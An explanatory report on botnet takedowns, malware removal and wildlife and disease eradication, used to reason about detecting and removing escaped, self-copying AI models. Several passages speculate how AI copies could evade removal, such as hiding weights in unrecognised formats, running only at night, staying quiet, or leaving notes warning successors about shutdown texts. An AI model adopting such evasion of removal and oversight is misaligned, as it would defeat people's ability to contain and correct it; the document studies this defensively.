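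## Botnet takedowns and what they leave behind

Defenders who cannot clean a million infected machines can try to cut off the operator's control of them. Police and security companies call this a takedown, but they also use the word for removing the malicious program from the machines. An operator can lose control within days, while removing the program takes much longer and never happens on many machines.

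### A takedown step by step

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Earlier versions of Zeus took orders from central servers, which defenders routinely tracked and blocked. GameOver Zeus, which appeared in September 2011, was a peer-to-peer botnet, in which infected machines pass instructions to one another. *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, by Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues, describes the new version as an apparent response to the tracking and blocking.

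Researchers first had to map every route the operators could use to send orders. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) describes three. Each machine kept a list of infected peers and fetched updates from them. It exchanged commands and stolen data with the operators through infected machines that relayed traffic, called proxies. As a backup, it could try 1,000 generated domain names a week. Defenders had to take over all three routes at about the same time, because the operators could have used any one to repair the others.

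A US court then authorised a substitute server and ordered the registries for endings such as .com to redirect the generated names to it. The court had no power over Russia's .ru registry, so it told American internet providers to block the generated .ru names. *Botnet Takedowns* (Addis and Garrick, 2014) reports that the Russian registry also blocked them.

At the end of May 2014, the defenders sent the infected machines false peer lists that led only to sinkholes. The machines could no longer update one another, but they could still reach the operators through the proxies. A machine switched to a new proxy only when its current one stopped answering, so internet providers had to help disconnect the old ones. Machines that tried the generated domain names received another false list from a server. Police also seized servers in 11 countries. Europol, the EU's police agency, ran the early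 shift and the FBI ran the late one.

The substitute servers recorded the address of every machine that contacted them. The FBI passed these addresses to national response teams and companies, which helped the owners remove the program.

About six weeks later, nearly all the active infected machines were out of the criminals' control, but the number of infected machines had fallen by only 31 percent, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. In Britain, where the operation received a lot of press coverage and many people installed antivirus tools, Addis and Garrick report that the number of addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds.

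This decline of 31 percent every six weeks was fast compared with Conficker's 37 percent in a typical year, presumably because owners care more about a program that empties bank accounts. Even if that rate held, a million infections would take more than four years to fall to one. Less than two months after the takedown, researchers found a new strain that shared most of the original's code but had no peer-to-peer links.

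A parallel operation against Cryptolocker, which GameOver Zeus helped to distribute, worked much better. Cryptolocker encrypted people's files and demanded money for the key. It had to contact its servers before it could encrypt anything, so once defenders blocked that contact, it was harmless on newly infected computers even if nobody had cleaned them.

### Command channels and how they fail

| Command channel | What defenders have to take | What can restore the operator's control |
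|---|---|---|
| One server | The server or its address | A backup channel, if the program has one |
| Generated domains | Every name on the list, for as long as infected machines look for them | One name that defenders missed or let lapse |
| Peer-to-peer links | The peer lists, the proxies and any backup channel | Machines that never received the false lists |
| Public blockchain | The servers named in its entries, one after another | A new entry |

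Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, in *SoK*, call centralised botnets "easy targets". PlugX, which obeyed whoever held one address, was an example.

Generated domains take more work to block, as Conficker showed. Cryptolocker generated 1,000 names a day, and one day's list involved registries in the United States, Britain and Russia. Somebody also has to keep blocking the names for years. Addis and Garrick ended their talk by asking what happens when the court orders expire, and raised the idea of a "registrar of last resort", which could presumably hold such names indefinitely.

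The Glupteba botnet had a backup channel that no court could seize. It had infected more than 1 million Windows computers, according to DLA Piper's *Google files groundbreaking civil suit to disrupt massive botnet with blockchain backup* (2021). If its servers stopped responding, an infected computer looked up payments from certain accounts on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger stored on computers around the world. The latest payment contained the encrypted address of a new server. According to Nozomi Networks, a security company, nobody can erase such a payment, and only someone with the account's secret key can send another. Defenders therefore could not delete the address or replace it with their own.

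In December 2021 Google sued two alleged operators and worked with other companies to take down Glupteba's servers. Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* warned that the operators would probably try to regain control through the blockchain. Nozomi later found that the operators had published a new server address there on 7 December, the day Google announced its action, and several more that month. The campaign then stopped, but a new one began in June 2022. It used more than a dozen Bitcoin accounts, up from four, and ten times as many servers hidden behind Tor, an anonymity network.

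Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reported in 2022 that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78 percent in a year. Nozomi thought Google had probably not severely damaged the operation, because the botnet had returned on a much larger scale. Both could be right, because Google counted infected machines, while Nozomi mainly counted the accounts and servers used to control them. The recovery continued in 2023, when Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a widespread new campaign.

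The blockchain also has a drawback for operators, because anyone can read it. Researchers who had worked out the encryption could see each new address as soon as the infected machines could. The machines usually read the blockchain through a few public websites, which companies can block on their own networks. Households are unlikely to do this, so a blockchain channel would probably last longest on home devices, such as those infected by the version of Kimwolf that used Ethereum.

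### Qakbot and Operation Endgame

In August 2023 the FBI went further than it had with GameOver Zeus and used the Qakbot botnet's own command channel to remove the malware. Qakbot spread mainly by spam email, and its operators sold access to infected computers to ransomware gangs. The FBI had gained access to the operators' computers and knew their encryption keys.

The warrant application, published by the Justice Department (2023), describes the FBI's plan. Some infected computers relayed orders to the rest. The FBI would replace the relay software with its own version, which used a new key to lock out the operators, and then direct all traffic to an FBI server. Infected computers checked in every one to four minutes, and the server would respond by instructing them to download an uninstaller.

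According to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the FBI identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including more than 200,000 in the United States. Krebs on Security (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the operation had removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of computers. The difference between these figures probably exaggerates how many infected computers the FBI missed. The 700,000 computers were infected at some time between September 2022 and June 2023, and their owners may have cleaned or replaced many of them by August. The uninstaller had also been available for only a few days when the operation was announced.

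Three months later Qakbot was back, according to Lyons, a reporter for The Register. US prosecutors allege that its leader, Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow, also found ways to work without a botnet. They say his group flooded employees' inboxes with spam and then tricked the employees into granting access to company computers, most recently in January 2025 (Justice Department, *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*). The takedown had removed many copies of the program but left its developers free to write and distribute more.

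Police have since targeted many such groups at once in Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates. In May 2024 they took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domains and arrested four people. In May 2025 they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued warrants for 20 suspects. In November 2025 they took down more than 1,000 servers in a network of hundreds of thousands of infected computers.

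These totals measure what police seized, not how many infected machines remained. The targets in May 2025 included Qakbot, nearly two years after its takedown, and Bumblebee, which police had already attacked in 2024.

### Cleaning strangers' computers

Deleting a program from somebody else's computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the program is malicious. In the United States, the FBI relies on Rule 41(b)(6)(B), a rule of criminal procedure written for botnets. It allows a single judge to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more court districts. In April 2021, the FBI used it to seek permission to uninstall hackers' tools from private email servers (Justice Department affidavit, 2021).

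Rule 41(b)(6)(B) allows agents to search computers and to "seize or copy" data, but it does not mention deletion, so the FBI treats deletion as a kind of seizure. In late 2023 it asked to delete malware from hundreds of old routers that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using to hide their location. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* argues that the routers were instruments of a crime and that agents may seize them even from innocent owners.

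Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) objected that the FBI probably did not know which computers were infected when it obtained the Qakbot warrant, since it did not take over the botnet until four days later. This seems mistaken, because the FBI had already collected the addresses of infected computers, and only computers with Qakbot could communicate with the botnet's servers. A better objection is that owners could not challenge the search beforehand. The FBI asked to delay telling them for up to 30 days after the search ended, to avoid warning the botnet's operators.

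National borders are another difficulty. The Qakbot warrant covered only computers in the United States, although the FBI expected infected computers throughout the world to download its file. An American warrant does not make deletion lawful abroad, even in the six other countries that took part in the operation.

Remote cleaning can also damage computers. The FBI tested its Qakbot files extensively, and before cleaning the routers it tried the delete command on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in that botnet. But no test can cover every combination of software on hundreds of thousands of private computers. If cleaning broke one computer in 10,000, a campaign that reached 700,000 would break 70, and some of those might be in hospitals. A program that spreads by itself to clean other machines is even riskier. Welchia, a worm released in 2003, removed another worm and installed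 Microsoft's patch, but its traffic overloaded many of the networks it was supposed to protect.

Successfully deleting a botnet's malware may still leave a computer in danger. The Qakbot uninstaller did not remove ransomware or other programs that Qakbot had already installed. The old routers would have remained open to reinfection, so the FBI also changed some of their settings in ways the owners could reverse.

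An escaped AI would be harder to identify than Qakbot. Before deleting an open-weight model remotely, defenders would need some sign that it had installed itself and that the computer's owner was not running it lawfully.

### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days of its release on 12 May 2017. That afternoon a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that the worm tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned. He registered it for about $11 to count the infected machines, as he often did with botnet domains. He did not know that WannaCry checked the domain before it did anything else and shut down if it received an answer.

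The worm's authors probably meant the check to detect researchers' test systems, many of which answer requests to any domain. If so, using one fixed name was a mistake, because anybody could register it. Hutchins was able to save many computers only because the authors made this mistake and his routine happened to exploit it.

The kill switch did not decrypt any files, protect computers that could not reach the domain, or fix the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Criminals tried to knock the domain offline using Mirai botnets, which would have let the worm resume its attacks. Versions without a working kill switch also appeared, and in August 2018 a WannaCry variant halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. An escaped AI might also contain a mistake that would let defenders stop it, but they could not count on finding it in time.

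### Copies that need no orders

The effect of cutting a command channel depends on how much the infected machines can do without it. Cryptolocker could do nothing without its channel. Qakbot could no longer install ransomware for its customers. Its operators also arranged the spam that spread it, so disrupting them reduced new infections. Conficker found its own targets and kept spreading after defenders blocked its domains.

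An AI agent that relies on a model hosted elsewhere is like Cryptolocker, because it stops working without that model. To stop a worm like Guan and colleagues', defenders would have to cut off every machine that held the model, much as they had to deal with every proxy in GameOver Zeus.

Copies that carry their own weights are more like Conficker, and they could also adapt. If defenders blocked all communication between them, each copy could still look for targets, break in and install the model again, so the reproduction number might hardly change. Separate branches of the population could no longer share what they had learned, but each copy could still pass its notes to the copies it made.

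Defenders would also have no equivalent of the Qakbot uninstaller, because Qakbot machines ran commands from anyone who had the right keys, and an AI copy might not accept commands from anyone. Copies that trusted messages from one another might accept false ones, as GameOver Zeus machines accepted false peer lists, but this is speculation.

The FBI counted computers infected with GameOver Zeus by using a sinkhole, a server that infected machines contact instead of the one controlled by the criminals. Defenders could not count AI copies this way if the copies acted without waiting for orders, because they would have no need to contact a server for instructions. Defenders could then remove thousands of copies without knowing how many were left.

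## Mindless replicators and opponents that adapt

Whether a threat returns after a clean-up depends partly on how it responds to the campaign. Conficker's creators kept changing its domain names while they wanted the botnet, but the program stayed the same after they abandoned it. Qakbot's developers resumed work within three months of losing their botnet.

Pests and germs adapt through selection, without planning. A rat that happens to survive a poison may have young that survive it too, and over several generations the population becomes more resistant. The people who run a botnet can respond within hours, and they can plan ahead for a takedown.

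Smallpox, rinderpest and the rats and goats on many islands were completely eradicated, but none of them could plan, so these successes are weak evidence about what would happen against an opponent that can. Some of them could evolve, but no vaccine-resistant strain of smallpox or rinderpest appeared. Even an opponent that does nothing new can be hard to remove: nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker after six years.

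### How survivors change a population

Pest controllers began to use warfarin, a poison that stops blood from clotting, around 1950. It worked well partly because it took days to act, so rats did not connect the illness with the bait. Rats eat only a little of any unfamiliar food and avoid it afterwards if it makes them ill, so a rat that survived a fast poison learned to leave the bait alone.

In 1958 warfarin failed to control rats on a farm in Scotland, and resistant rats later appeared in Wales, Denmark, the United States and elsewhere. They had a slightly different form of the enzyme that warfarin blocks. Manufacturers developed stronger poisons of the same type in the 1970s, and some rats now resist several of those too. Mosquitoes also evolved resistance to the insecticides used in the malaria campaigns.

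A poison that kills 99 percent of a population can produce resistance quickly. Suppose that 10 rats in 10,000 are resistant and the poison kills 99 percent of the others. About 100 ordinary rats survive with the 10 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from 0.1 to 9 percent. If the population grows back to 10,000 and the pest controllers repeat the treatment, about 1,000 rats survive, and 91 percent of them are resistant. A third treatment kills only 9 percent of the rats.

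This happens only if the survivors differ from the rest in a way that their young inherit. Rats that survived because nobody put bait near their burrow would have young as vulnerable as any others. The inherited difference does not have to be resistance to the poison. In the 1980s pest controllers put poison in sweet baits for cockroaches, and some populations evolved to taste glucose as bitter, so they stopped eating the bait even though the poison could still have killed them.

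Combining methods makes it much less likely that any animal can resist them all. If one rat in 1,000 resists the poison and, independently, one in 1,000 avoids traps, only one in a million does both. A population of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of containing even one such rat. The campaign against possums on Kapiti Island had this advantage because it combined three methods.

Selection could also act on AI copies. Copies of one model start with identical weights, but they may differ in their notes, their settings and how they store their files. If a scan deleted 99 percent of them and the rest had stored their weights in a form it could not recognise, the survivors might pass that form on to all their copies. Resistance can also have drawbacks. Some warfarin-resistant rats need far more vitamin K in their food, so they do worse than other rats where nobody is using the poison. Similarly,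 an AI copy that ran only at night to avoid notice would take longer to spread.

### TrickBot and Emotet

TrickBot and Emotet were two of the largest botnets of 2020. Their operators sold access to infected computers to other criminals, who often installed ransomware.

TrickBot came under attack first, on 22 September 2020, when its own servers began sending infected computers false settings that directed each computer to report to itself instead of to the operators. The security company Intel 471 saw the servers send correct settings again later that day and estimated that the operators had lost several thousand computers. A second attack followed on 1 October. The Washington Post then reported, citing four US officials, that the US military's Cyber Command was running an operation against TrickBot.

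Microsoft began a separate action on 12 October, with a court order against TrickBot's servers. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners identified 69 core servers and disabled 62 of them within about a week. The operators tried to add 59 more, and the defenders disabled all but one of those. In one case, the defenders located a batch of new servers, worked out how to act against them legally and shut them down in less than three hours.

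Microsoft wanted to protect the US election on 3 November, and this pressure probably helped. The company found that the operators were spending their time on new servers rather than new attacks, and had turned to a rival gang to deliver their software.

But the action did not remove TrickBot. Microsoft had disabled 94 percent of only those servers it had identified, and TrickBot had other ways to restore contact. It used the Tor anonymity network and EmerDNS, a decentralised system of internet names in which no company can delete an entry. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims in 149 countries over roughly the next year. Intel 471 had predicted that the operators could rebuild with little trouble even if defenders cleaned every infected computer at once.

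Police tested almost exactly that prediction on Emotet. The malware appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details, and it spread mainly through infected Word documents attached to emails. Its operators ran several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of these servers.

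The police kept the servers running and replaced the Emotet program on them with a file of their own, which the infected computers downloaded during a routine update. The file connected the computers to the police and locked out the operators. Investigators had found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

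On 25 April, German police used the same route to uninstall Emotet, as HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021) describes. Their first file had not removed any other malware that Emotet had installed, which for years had included TrickBot.

Emotet was gone for less than seven months after that. On the evening of Sunday 14 November, computers infected with TrickBot began to download a new version of Emotet. The security blog cyber.wtf (2021) reported the find and noted that someone had compiled the program just before its release. The newly infected computers soon sent spam to infect others. By December, Ladutska and colleagues saw at least half as much Emotet activity as before the seizure. The new version had different encryption and another disguise, a fake installer for ordinary Windows software.

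Accounts differ on whether police had arrested anyone. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, mentions two arrests, while OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) says that Ukrainian police had identified two suspects. Either way, enough people still had the program's code and knew how to use it. They also had partners, and Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites the security firm AdvIntel's view that the gang behind the Conti ransomware had a large part in the return.

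Emotet could have come back even if the uninstaller had removed it from every infected computer. In this respect, its return was more like a release of smallpox from a laboratory than an outbreak from a village that the eradication campaign had missed. An open-weight AI model could come back in the same way from a copy that anyone had saved.

### Arrests and money

Emotet's operators could rebuild because they were still free. Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam, shows what an arrest can add to a takedown. Researchers took over its predecessor, Waledac, in September 2010, and the first version of Kelihos appeared three months later. Defenders took over that version in September 2011, and a second surfaced within three weeks. It was three times the size of the first, according to The Register's *Staggering Kelihos zombie army smacked down AGAIN* (2012). After defenders took over the second version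 in early 2012, the next was running within 20 minutes, according to a security news report republished by Vulners. The gang had apparently prepared it in advance.

A further takedown in 2013 also failed to end Kelihos. On 7 April 2017, Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, in Barcelona. US authorities took over the whole peer-to-peer network at almost the same time, and this time nobody rebuilt it. CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER* calls the version taken over in 2017 the botnet's last.

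The arrest was probably decisive, because earlier takeovers had also cut infected machines off from the operator without lasting success. However, the police seized servers and backup domains in 2017 as well, so the arrest's effect is hard to isolate. The arrest did not clean any computers, and in the first five days machines at 222,792 internet addresses contacted the defenders' servers, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet* (2017).

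Rapper Bot, a botnet of about 65,000 household devices, flooded websites with traffic for paying customers. One of its control servers was on an account paid for through PayPal, and the payment records led investigators to a 22-year-old man in Oregon, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). On 6 August 2025, federal agents searched his home and took over the botnet's controls, and the attacks stopped.

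The threat of arrest had influenced Rapper Bot's operators even before the search. They limited most customers to attacks of 60 seconds and kept the botnet to a size they hoped would escape notice. They also refused to attack a well-known security journalist, because a rival botnet, Aisuru, had done so and attracted too much attention.

Even so, Aisuru quickly expanded to fill the gap left by Rapper Bot's removal, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. *FBI takes down major botnet but accidentally frees 95,000 devices* (Hamid) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Aisuru seized more than a quarter of the devices freed by an FBI takedown. By October 2025, Aisuru had an estimated 300,000 devices (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). The arrest ended one botnet but left the devices insecure, and another operator was competing for them.

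Defenders can also try to make a botnet unprofitable, but its profit margins can be large. Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes a finding by Britain's National Crime Agency that Emotet's group moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. These figures suggest that defenders would have had to raise the group's costs perhaps twentyfold to make it give up, although money moved is not the same as profit.

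If an AI population has no human operator, police have no operator to arrest. If it rents servers, it may still need money, and then payment companies could close its accounts and investigators could trace them. People who opened accounts or moved money for it could go to prison. But a population that ran entirely on hijacked machines would not need money, accounts or human helpers. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm ran on stolen computing power, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra.

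If a criminal had released the AI, arresting them would stop them from improving it or releasing it again. But the copies already out would keep running, whereas Levashov's botnet could not send new spam campaigns without his instructions. The threat of removal might make a capable enough AI cautious, just as the threat of arrest did to Rapper Bot's operators. Caution could limit the damage the AI did, but if its copies stayed few and quiet, they would also be harder to find.

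### How far present AI copies can adapt

Current AI copies fall somewhere between evolving pests and human operators. A single copy can change its methods much faster than a rat population can evolve, but no escaped AI population has shown an organised response like that of TrickBot's operators.

| Ability | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Change the method when an attack fails | Yes, in Guan and colleagues' worm, with a model that fits on one graphics processor |
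| Pass lessons on to later copies | Yes, in Anthropic's test of setting up inference |
| Coordinate hundreds of agents | Yes, in the Hugging Face attack, but with OpenAI's models on computers that OpenAI presumably controlled |
| Retrain the model's own weights while spreading | Not attempted in Anthropic's tests |
| Respond to a campaign to remove the copies | Untested |

The abilities in the table belong to different systems. The agents that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face relied on models that would need far more hardware than a television box has. The models that can run on cheap devices have adapted mostly to technical problems, such as an unfamiliar chip, rather than to opponents who change their tactics in response.

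Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to become polymorphic, meaning able to change both its recognisable features and its behaviour. This seems too strict, because a copy can behave differently after reading a note from its predecessor, and a program can change the form of a stored file without changing what the model does. His claim is more persuasive for lasting changes to what a model knows or how well it reasons, which would generally require training. Training needs more memory and processing power than inference does.

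Better small models and reliable communication between copies would bring the copies closer to planning. If one copy learned that defenders had cleaned a neighbouring machine, it could warn the others. News about the campaign might also help them, since Guan and colleagues' worm could already use published security warnings. But the quickest route would be a human accomplice who watched the defenders and sent the copies new instructions.

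If defenders blocked communication between copies, the population would adapt more as rats do, through whichever copies happened to survive. Each copy would have to work out the defenders' campaign from its own experience, and most copies that defenders found would be deleted before they could pass anything on. Arresting the accomplice would have a similar effect.

### Identical copies and identical weaknesses

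Identical copies have the same weaknesses, so whatever stops one should stop them all. Emotet is a good test of this because its copies once shared a serious flaw. *EmoCrash* (Quinn, 2020) describes how Quinn and colleagues at the security firm Binary Defense found the flaw within about 48 hours of a new version's release. A small piece of data, stored in the right place on a computer, made Emotet crash before it could install itself.

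From 12 February 2020 the firm distributed this protection privately to defenders around the world, so that Emotet's developers would not learn of the flaw. It worked until 6 August, when an Emotet update removed the faulty code. Quinn counts 182 days from the discovery, but Emotet sent no spam from 7 February to 17 July, so the protection worked against the botnet at full strength for only about 20 days.

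It also worked only on computers where somebody had installed it. Emotet still infected computers on a huge scale in 2020, even though every copy had the same flaw for more than half the year. Exploiting a shared flaw can protect prepared machines very well, but it may not end an outbreak, because defenders still have to reach the other machines.

An AI model might have more durable weaknesses than malware like Emotet, whose developers could fix it with an update. If a certain text reliably made a model stop what it was doing, escaped copies would have to retrain their weights to remove the weakness, or add software to filter out the text. If the model was open-weight, defenders could also run it themselves and search for such texts without alerting the escaped copies.

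Defenders might not have to reach the copies one by one, because a worm that looks for new targets will also attack decoys. If 1 percent of the machines that seemed vulnerable were decoys holding the text, a copy that attacked 100 of them at random would have a 63 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy (1 − 0.99^100). But it might have made many new copies by then.

Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because a model's output is usually partly random. A text that stopped a copy 99 percent of the time would leave one in a hundred running by chance. If that copy carried on as before, its descendants would be just as vulnerable, and after three encounters with the text only one copy in a million would still be running. But if it left a note warning its successors about the text, they would inherit the protection, as young rats inherit resistance to warfarin.

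Defenders would therefore do best to find several unrelated weaknesses and exploit them all at once, before any copy could learn about them one at a time. They would have to repeat the work for each model in a mixed swarm, since a text that stopped one model might not affect another.

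## Finding the last survivors and proving absence

Late in a successful eradication campaign, searches find almost nothing, and the last survivors are the most expensive to find. When searches find nothing at all, the campaign's managers have to decide whether the population is gone or they have missed some survivors. If they stop too early, one working copy of an AI model could be enough to restart an outbreak.

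### Why the last few cost the most

Hunters removed 79,579 feral goats from Santiago, one of the Galápagos Islands, over four and a half years. In *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011) put the cost at $6.1 million. Removing the last 1,000 goats took a year and a half and cost $2 million, or about $2,000 each, compared with about $52 each for the others. The final few cost more than $10,000 each.

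Much of this increase occurs because a search costs the same however few animals are left. Suppose one search costs $100,000 and finds 30 percent of the animals present. If there are 10,000 animals, it finds 3,000 at about $33 each. If there are ten, it finds three at about $33,000 each. The same would apply to scans for AI copies.

Searches often become less effective when few animals are left, because a lone animal behaves differently from one in a dense population. Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005) reports that James Russell, a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, and New Zealand's Department of Conservation released a single rat onto a rat-free island of 9.5 hectares. The rat avoided many kinds of trap and swam 400 metres to another island. Catching it took 18 weeks and several detection and trapping methods used at once. This was only one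 rat, but in a later experiment researchers released five male rats individually, and each ranged much more widely than rats do in dense populations. Traps laid out for a dense population may be in the wrong places for a lone survivor.

The Galápagos hunters used captured goats to find the survivors. Goats are sociable, so the hunters fitted some with radio collars and let them go. These "Judas" goats sought out other goats, and the hunters followed the radio signal and shot the companions. On Isabela, a much larger island than Santiago, hunters in helicopters killed 55,657 goats and then released more than 700 Judas goats to find the rest. Over the next 465 days they shot another 4,524 goats, about three-quarters of which were with a Judas goat. The campaign cleared the northern part of Isabela, though a few goats remained in the south. It cost $65 per goat, compared with $81 on Santiago.

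Defenders might do something similar with a captured AI copy by leaving it running under observation and waiting for other copies to contact it. Nobody has tried this. It could work against copies that share notes or divide up work, but it would not find a copy that had its own weights and never communicated with the others.

### What an empty search proves

An empty search makes absence more likely, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount. Let q be the probability, before searching, that something survives, and let d be the chance that one search detects it if it does. If nothing survives, every search is empty. If something survives, n searches in a row all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. After n empty searches, the probability of absence is therefore

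(1 − q) ÷ [(1 − q) + q(1 − d)^n].

Suppose there is initially a 50 percent chance that a survivor remains, and each search has a 30 percent chance of detecting it. Eight searches would all miss a survivor with probability 0.7^8, or 5.8 percent, so after eight searches that find nothing, the probability of absence is 1 ÷ 1.058, or 94.5 percent.

This assumes that every survivor is detectable. If one survivor in ten is undetectable by this search, such as an AI copy stored in a form that the scan doesn't recognise, the chance of missing a survivor in all n searches is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^n, which never falls below 0.1. The probability of absence then can't exceed 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91 percent, however many searches find nothing.

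| Empty searches | Probability of absence if every survivor is detectable | If one survivor in ten is undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80.6% | 76.0% |
| 8 | 94.5% | 86.8% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 90.9% |

Adding a different search method helps more than repeating the first. If each method misses one survivor in ten, and their misses are independent, only one in a hundred escapes both, and the limit rises to 99 percent.

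When managers of a campaign against feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island, California, stopped finding pigs, they had to work out whether the pigs were gone or had become better at escaping detection (*Facing the dilemma at eradication's end*, 2007). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Island pig eradication completed*, hunters killed 5,036 pigs at a cost of $5 million, and the managers announced success in 2007 after monitoring the island since the last confirmed kill in 2006.

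Ramsey, Parkes and Morrison (2009), in *Quantifying eradication success*, calculated how much searching would justify that announcement. The answer depended heavily on how confident the managers had been beforehand, unless the managers searched very intensively. From the air, that meant flying more than 30 kilometres for each square kilometre of land, or about 7,500 kilometres for the whole island. Prior confidence matters in the example above too. After eight empty searches, somebody who began 90 percent sure of success is 99.4 percent sure, while somebody who began 10 percent sure is only 66 percent sure. After 20 searches, the second person is also more than 99 percent sure. Defenders should therefore check whether their evidence would convince a sceptic before they declare an AI outbreak over.

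The formula also treats the number of survivors as fixed, which understates the value of waiting. If one active copy escaped a scan and its descendants doubled every three days, there would be about five copies a week later. A scan with a 30 percent chance of detecting each copy would then miss all five only 17 percent of the time. Survivors that multiply are soon detected, so the difficult cases are those that stay inactive.

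### When to stop looking

*Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) calls it "fanciful" to think anyone can be sure an invasive species is gone. It advises managers to keep surveying until the expected cost of another survey exceeds its expected benefit, rather than aim for an arbitrary level of confidence such as 95 or 99 percent. The benefit is a lower risk of declaring success too early, after which the species could spread again.

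In the example with even odds, suppose each search costs $10,000 and a premature declaration would cost $1 million. A tenth empty search lowers the chance of a missed survivor from 3.9 to 2.7 percent, which reduces the expected loss by about $11,000. An eleventh would reduce it by only about $8,000, less than the search costs, so the managers should stop at ten. If a premature declaration would cost $1 billion, a thousand times more, they should stop at 29, only about three times as many searches.

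This conclusion changes if one survivor in ten is undetectable. The chance of a missed survivor then never falls below about 9 percent, so if missing one costs $1 billion, the expected loss never falls below about $91 million. Under the rule, defenders would still stop repeating a search that no longer reduces the risk. But they should then spend the money on another way of detecting copies and on preparing for the outbreak to return, rather than relax their defences.

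The rule also depends on how quickly one thinks the probability of survival falls. For the weed *Helenium amarum*, Regan and colleagues calculated that managers could stop after three years without finding a plant. Later researchers used the same records with a different formula for that probability and got 11 years.

A campaign against feral cats on San Nicolas, another Californian island, shows how managers can use such rules. By April 2010 they had removed 57 cats. *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California* (Ramsey, Parkes and colleagues, 2010) estimated from the decline in catches as trapping continued that between one and four cats remained, most likely one. The managers found and removed two more in June.

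Ramsey and colleagues compared two rules for when to stop searching after the last capture, starting from no particular belief about whether cats remained. The first rule, being 99 percent sure of success, required 427 camera-nights (one camera running for one night) without a cat. The second, minimising the total expected cost, required 1,196, because a camera-night cost only $1.70 and repeating the whole campaign would cost $1.4 million. The managers ran 3,294 camera-nights and also walked 270 kilometres looking for tracks and other signs, which together cost about $26,000 at the study's prices. The results from either method alone implied a probability below 0.03 percent that a cat had survived. Stopping too soon would have been a much more expensive mistake than searching for too long, and it is likely to be the worse mistake with a dangerous AI too.

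Defenders could not use sinkholes to count AI copies that need no orders, but they could partly make up for this with the method used to estimate how many cats remained. If three identical scans, each followed by deletion, found 3,000, 2,100 and 1,470 copies, the steady 30 percent fall would imply that about 3,430 remained. The method would work only if the population had hardly grown between scans, and the estimate would leave out copies that the scan could not recognise.

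### Certifying smallpox eradication

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and a global commission concluded in December 1979 that the disease was gone. According to the review *Smallpox*, international commissions visited 79 countries, another 121 submitted statements, and health workers collected 17,000 specimens. They also offered well-publicised rewards to anyone who reported a confirmed case, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*.

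Examiners also looked for scars from past smallpox infections. In India in 1977, they examined about 275,000 preschool children and found none. A scar on a child that young would have been evidence that the disease had spread within the past few years. If one preschool child in 90,000 had been scarred, a random sample of this size would have had about a 95 percent chance of including a scarred child.

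The virus was also unable to cause latent or persistent infections, which *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* lists as one of the reasons the campaign succeeded. To survive, it had to infect somebody new every few weeks. With about two weeks between rounds of cases, any surviving chain of infection would have gone through more than 50 rounds between the last natural case and the commission's decision. Even if health workers had only a 10 percent chance of noticing each round, their chance of missing 50 in a row would have been about 0.5 percent.

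Slower diseases need longer waits or better surveillance. WHO requires three years without Guinea worm under adequate nationwide surveillance, as *Progress Toward Global Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease) Eradication, January 2023–June 2024* explains. Three years covers only about three rounds of infection, because the worm takes about a year to emerge. Surveillance with a 10 percent chance of noticing each round would miss all three 73 percent of the time.

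Three years is also the minimum for certifying a region free of polio, which often spreads without symptoms. Certifiers require sensitive surveillance and progress towards securing the virus in laboratories, according to *Polio-Free Certification and Lessons Learned*.

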